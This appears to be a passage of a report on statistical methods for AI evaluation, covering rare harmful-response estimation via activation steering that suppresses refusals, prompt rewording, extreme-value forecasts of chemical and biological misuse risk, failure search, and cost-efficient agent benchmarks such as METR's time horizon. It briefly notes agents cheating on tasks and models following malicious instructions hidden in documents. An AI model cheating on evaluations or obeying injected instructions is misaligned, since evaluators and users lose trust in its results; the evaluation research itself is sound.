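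The method assumes that the unsafe version fails in all the ways that the original does. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version produces the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million. In a test of 500 samples, the second kind will almost certainly be absent, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one in 2,000 such tests, a response of the second kind appears, and its weight of 50 adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. In all the other tests, the evaluator gets no warning, because the harmful responses they see all have the same small weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also stress that the observed weights can't show whether the sample has missed a kind of failure (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

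Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by adding a vector to a model's activations to make the model less likely to refuse. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

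These comparisons left out requests for which none of the 10,000 responses was harmful, so they don't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by plain sampling. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate precisely, such as a particular token appearing in the output. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the event more likely while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the fine-tuning. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for a typical event were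 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and a token appearing is a much simpler event than a harmful plan.

Even when harmful responses to one prompt are rare, a small change in wording can make them much more common. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

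Searching for rare prompts can also give misleading estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models and outputs triggered by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the output, so it returned an estimate of zero. Of the two other methods they compared, one tended to overestimate. That method did better than the other when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, but worse in most cases when both kinds of error counted about equally. An evaluator therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

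### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach breaks one rare event into several common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random prompts make a model produce an extremely long response. They ran up to 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest responses, and generated variations of those prompts that gave responses at least that long. They then kept the top 10% of the new set and repeated the process.

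For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

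The method needs a measure of severity with useful intermediate values, such as response length, and it assumes that the worst failures can be reached through milder ones. But if a model either deletes a database or does nothing unusual, there may be no milder stage to continue from.

The result also depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generated theirs by using a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings. When they changed the second model, the estimate for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They describe their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

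In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the responses themselves. They pause partly written responses and give more of the sampling budget to those whose internal activations suggest a failure is coming. The method doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model, but it works well only if the activations give some early sign of the failure.

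### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt would be to produce a harmful behaviour, among far more prompts than they tested. They measured the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). They fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare prompts with scores that high are, and extended the line to rarer prompts.

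Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, and the tenth-worst produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and the worst once in 1,000. Prompts in the top 1% then have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and those in the top 0.1% at least 10⁻³. Extending the straight line through these two points multiplies the exponent by 0.75 for each further factor of ten in rarity. The forecast is therefore about 0.6% (10⁻²·²⁵) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 2% (10⁻¹·⁶⁹) for the worst of 100,000.

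A line through so few points is sensitive to each of them. If the worst prompt had succeeded once in 500 attempts instead of once in 1,000, a line through the same two points would give 6% for 100,000 prompts. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. A kind of prompt that is far more dangerous than the rest, but too rare to appear in the test, would not fit that pattern.

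Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk that Claude models would give dangerous chemical and biological information across 10,000 to 90,000 later prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its estimates were too low 72% of the time.

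Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though many of the prompts in that test were much more likely to succeed. All the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers changed their methods.

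Importance sampling can supply the probabilities for this kind of forecast. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% had another version in the 30%. This is easier than predicting the response to new kinds of request.

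### Searching for failures

An evaluator who only wants examples of failure can ignore failure rates and look where failures seem likely. ProEval, a system by Huang and colleagues, uses the same Gaussian process to estimate average scores by Bayesian quadrature and to search for failures. The search considers tasks that the Gaussian process predicts the model may fail, and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. This steers it away from near-copies of failures it has already found. A second version gives likely failures to another language model as examples and asks for new, harder tasks. A third also assigns each new task a topic, to make the failures more varied.

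Each search ran 100 tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new tasks. These are the shares of tests that produced a failure, using unadjusted text embeddings:

| Search method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks, random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing tasks, guided | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New tasks, unguided | 30.3% | 7.3% |
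| New tasks, guided | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New tasks, guided, with assigned topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Guidance made failures about three to four times as common among existing tasks. The results for new tasks are more mixed. On StrategyQA, unguided writing produced more failures than writing with assigned topics, but its failures were much more alike. GPT-5, which failed less often, failed 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style tests written with assigned topics and adjusted embeddings, compared with 5.1% of those written without guidance.

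The failures in these experiments were wrong answers to reasoning questions. These errors are far more common than severe harms, so the experiments don't show that the search would find a failure that occurs once in a million requests.

### Why the share found isn't the rate in use

A search that finds failures in 48% of its tests doesn't show that the model fails 48% of the time. In this made-up example, 1% of the requests that a model gets concern a risky topic, and a search runs 90 of its 100 tests there:

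| Requests | Share in use | True failure rate | Tests | Failures found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky topic | 1% | 40% | 90 | 36 | 0.011 |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |

The search finds failures in 36% of its tests, but the true failure rate in use is 0.5%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by multiplying each failure by the share of such cases in use divided by their share of the tests. Here that weight is 0.011, so the estimate is 36% × 0.011, or 0.4%.

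That estimate is less certain than it looks, because ten tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26% among all the other requests. If one of those ten tests had failed, its weight of 9.9 would have raised the estimate to about 10%.

The weighting also requires the evaluator to draw requests at random within each group and to know how common each group is in use. ProEval's search always picks the task with the highest value, so the other tasks have no chance of selection, and no weights can correct for that. When a language model invents a new task, nobody knows how often users would ask something similar. An evaluator who wants a failure rate as well as examples of failures therefore has to set aside part of the budget for random trials.

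### How an isolated failure disappears

Kernels and ability scores reduce the number of tests needed by assuming that failures follow a pattern, so they are least reliable for severe failures that don't fit the pattern. Suppose an evaluator expects a 1% chance of failure on each of two similar requests, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.9. If the model handles the first safely, the predicted chance of failure on the second falls to 0.1%, and 81% of the uncertainty about it disappears. Both estimation and the search for failures will then tend to skip the second request. But two wordings of almost the same question can have very different rates of harm, as the request about xenophobic attitudes shows.

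Summarizing safety as a single ability has a similar effect. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 and a task has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1. The fitted chance of a safe response is 98%, so an adaptive test will rarely choose the task, even though a failure on such an easy task could be the most alarming result. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed tests, they also discarded tasks on which past models' results hardly varied. A test built this way would leave out a task on which every past model was safe, and so would miss the first new model to fail it.

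Even when the test includes a failure, the score may not reflect it. Spagliardi and colleagues reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe, so helping with a weapon can count the same as a mildly offensive joke. In their item-response model, a failure affects the score more if the task separates past models sharply, regardless of how much harm the failure would cause. They also acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model that refuses direct requests for harmful help may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. For the few categories where one failure would be unacceptable, the evaluator can avoid these problems by running every task and reporting each failure separately.

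## How few tasks are enough for agents whose tasks take hours?

One attempt at a long agent task can cost several dollars, so leaving out a task saves more money than leaving out a short question. But benchmarks made of long tasks are usually small, so there is less evidence to start with.

### Small pools and variable results

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, one run of those 50 typically costs $163, and the cost per task ranges from $0.08 to $32. Running the tests also takes time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, launches about 1,000 runs to test one model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that this takes one to two weeks or more, rather than the day it could take in theory, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check for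 cheating.

Even a complete run of so few tasks can distinguish only agents of very different ability. Suppose two agents get different results on six tasks, and the same agent solves all six. If the agents were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five tasks it would be 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. On a benchmark of 48 tasks, a significant gap must therefore be at least six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points.

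Real gaps usually have to be larger to be significant, because each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best agent, which cost $170.78, scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, but the difference in scores wasn't significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

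Repeated runs on the same tasks add less information than you would expect from the number of runs. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data had the same result every time. As with the programming problems earlier, running a new task is usually more informative than repeating an old one, but a small pool soon runs out of new tasks.

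The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries. A model's past results in one scaffold may be a poor guide to its results in another. Selecting tasks carefully doesn't remove these difficulties. With 10% of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks, BestRand's average error was still 4.8 points.

### Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty

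*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. As in adaptive testing, such tasks tend to give the most information about ability. On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It would save about $450 of the $720 it costs to run a typical agent on the six benchmarks with price data.

The table shows rank correlations with the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of dividing the agents into past and new ones. The random tests had the same number of tasks as the filtered ones.

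| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks removed | Filter | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 56% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 165 | 50% | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| USACO | 307 | 70% | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 50 | 58% | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 44% | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 68% | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
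| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 67% | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |

The filter beat the average random draw by less than 0.02 on the first four benchmarks and by much more on the last three. The paper argues against random sampling largely by comparing the filter's average result with the worst random draws. This comparison favors the filter because each worst draw is the lowest of hundreds of results.

Predicted rankings stayed accurate when the new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds or appeared later than the past ones, but predicted scores became less accurate. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R², the share of the variation in agents' full scores that the predictions explain, was 0.90 when the researcher left out one agent at a time, 0.71 for later agents and 0.65 for new scaffolds. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. On Online-Mind2Web with a new scaffold,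 R² was negative, which means the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for every agent.

New software can't explain all of this, because R² was lowest, at 0.54, when the researcher put a random fifth of the agents aside. Most of the benchmarks had results from fewer than 40 agents, so a fifth was often only three to eight agents, and R² is unstable in such small groups.

The rule needs full results from five to ten agents to start with, and closer to 15 for stable rankings. It also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65.

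### Why the subset can't report a score

In this made-up benchmark, 40 tasks are easy, 30 are medium and 30 are hard. The filter keeps only the medium ones.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Filtered score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 56% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% |

B leads A by 14 points on the full benchmark but by 30 on the filtered one, because the filter removes the tasks on which A and B do about equally well. The filtered scores also depend on how strong the past agents were. If the past agents had been stronger, the same rule would have kept harder tasks, and A and B would both have scored lower.

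An evaluator can use past agents' results to convert filtered scores into full ones, but the conversion assumes that new agents have the same pattern of strengths. C has a different pattern, perhaps because its scaffold lets it work for longer and finish hard tasks that earlier agents failed. A and C have the same filtered score, so any conversion based on that score alone gives them the same full score, although C's is 12 points higher. The ranking is also wrong, because it shows them as tied. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore recommends reporting rankings rather than filtered scores, and running the full benchmark occasionally, especially after a large jump in capabilities.

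### When more tasks don't help

In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in results by source. For n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

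reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk))

M is the variance in the models' overall strength. T measures how much their relative strength changes from task to task, and S measures how much it changes between scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, including chance differences between runs. Agent leaderboards rarely repeat a run under identical conditions, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate those differences from the rest of E.

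More tasks shrink T/n and E/(nk) but leave S/k untouched. Suppose M and T are 1, S is 0.5 and E is 3.3:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |

Half as many tasks in twice as many scaffolds would beat any number of tasks in two scaffolds.

On the real benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Scaffolds didn't clearly differ more than models in overall strength, but they probably influenced which tasks an agent solved more than models did. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds.

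An evaluator who wants to rank complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, can count differences between scaffolds as part of the result. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 when these differences were counted. This is consistent with the many insignificant differences that Srinivasan and Menzies found, because reliability is high when the strongest and weakest systems are far apart, even if neighbouring ones are too close to separate.

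Spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves a general ranking of models more than adding tasks to one benchmark does. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

When models were ranked on subsets of the existing tasks, the rank correlation with the full data was 0.932 with 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.976 with 30. These correlations don't reflect errors caused by the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds, because the subsets and the full data share both. Reliability is a squared correlation, so a reliability of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.84 with the models' strength across new tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks.

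### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the problem of fitting difficulties to past models by measuring difficulty in human time. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, for a human expert, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It says nothing about how long the agent itself works. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

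log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

P is the chance of success and t is the time experts take. The horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.5. Its chance of success is 38% on a four-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour one. Its chance is at least 80% only on tasks that take experts 18 minutes or less.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is in effect an item-response model, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. It doesn't need past models' results, and it can assign different difficulties to tasks that no model has solved. However, METR has to pay professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

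The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI agents. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curve predicted results on left-out tasks better than the formula did.

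The published intervals for recent models are very wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

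The information formula for adaptive tests can be used to estimate roughly how many tasks a narrower interval would take. If β is 0.5, a task exactly as long as the horizon gives 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625 units of information. A 95% interval that extends a factor of two in each direction requires a standard error of about half a doubling, which takes about 60 such tasks. Tasks a sixteenth as long each give less than half as much information, and they help only if the curve has the right shape.

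Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans matters less than the shortage of long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. If METR's experts were all unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter their growth rate.

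Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) presents new measurements from METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can grade may therefore overstate the length of tasks that models can complete when the work needs judgement.

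### Stopping a run early

An evaluator can also save money within each task by stopping the run early. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent made its only code change, a correct one, at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. Their method, EarlyEval, trains two programs on past agents' runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. It stops a new run as soon as either program is confident enough, and records the predicted result.

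On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs, and 95% of its predictions were right. This saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. On the other two benchmarks, it saved between 13% and 25% of the steps and changed scores by about two points or less.

Random sampling would have done about as well as EarlyEval on SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out a random 26% of the 500 tasks gives an average error of about 1.0 points for an agent that scores 70%. Unlike random sampling, EarlyEval still gives a result for every task. An evaluator could let a random share of the stopped runs finish and use prediction correction to remove the bias from EarlyEval's score.

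### A subset for computer-use agents

*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) selects small sets of test tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It treats two tasks as similar if past agents had similar results on them, and selects the subset with the smallest energy distance from the full benchmark, the same measure that support points minimise.

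The chosen size was the smallest subset with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 on agents left out of the selection. The correlation also had to hold with one task more and one task fewer, which makes a lucky result less likely. This took 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, 26 of 143 in CUA-World and 38 of 184 in MyPCBench. The method saved the smallest share of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where it needed 52 of 63. Runs there were also much longer, with GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting taking about 21 minutes per task, compared with about two minutes on OSWorld.

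### Choosing an agent under a cost cap

A team can choose which agent to buy without an accurate score for every candidate. Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, which spends about the same amount on each remaining agent, drops the less accurate half and repeats. They counted a choice as good if the agent's running cost was within a set limit and its accuracy wasn't significantly below that of the best agent within that limit. On SWE-bench, successive halving made a good choice 80% of the time with 6.6% of the money needed to run every agent on every task.

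That standard is lenient, because 40% of the pairs of agents on this benchmark didn't differ significantly. The result also depends on the evaluator knowing what each task will cost before running it. The advantage over other methods was smaller without that knowledge, or when the team required the method to find the single best agent.

Cost estimates can also be wrong. The leaderboard published a cost of $489 for one agent, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $42 from the agent's token records. The published figure was too high mainly because it counted reused input incorrectly. On SWE-bench, filtering for medium-difficulty tasks caused a smaller error in the other direction, underestimating the cost of running the full benchmark by 20%. A team that relied on that estimate could choose an agent it couldn't afford.
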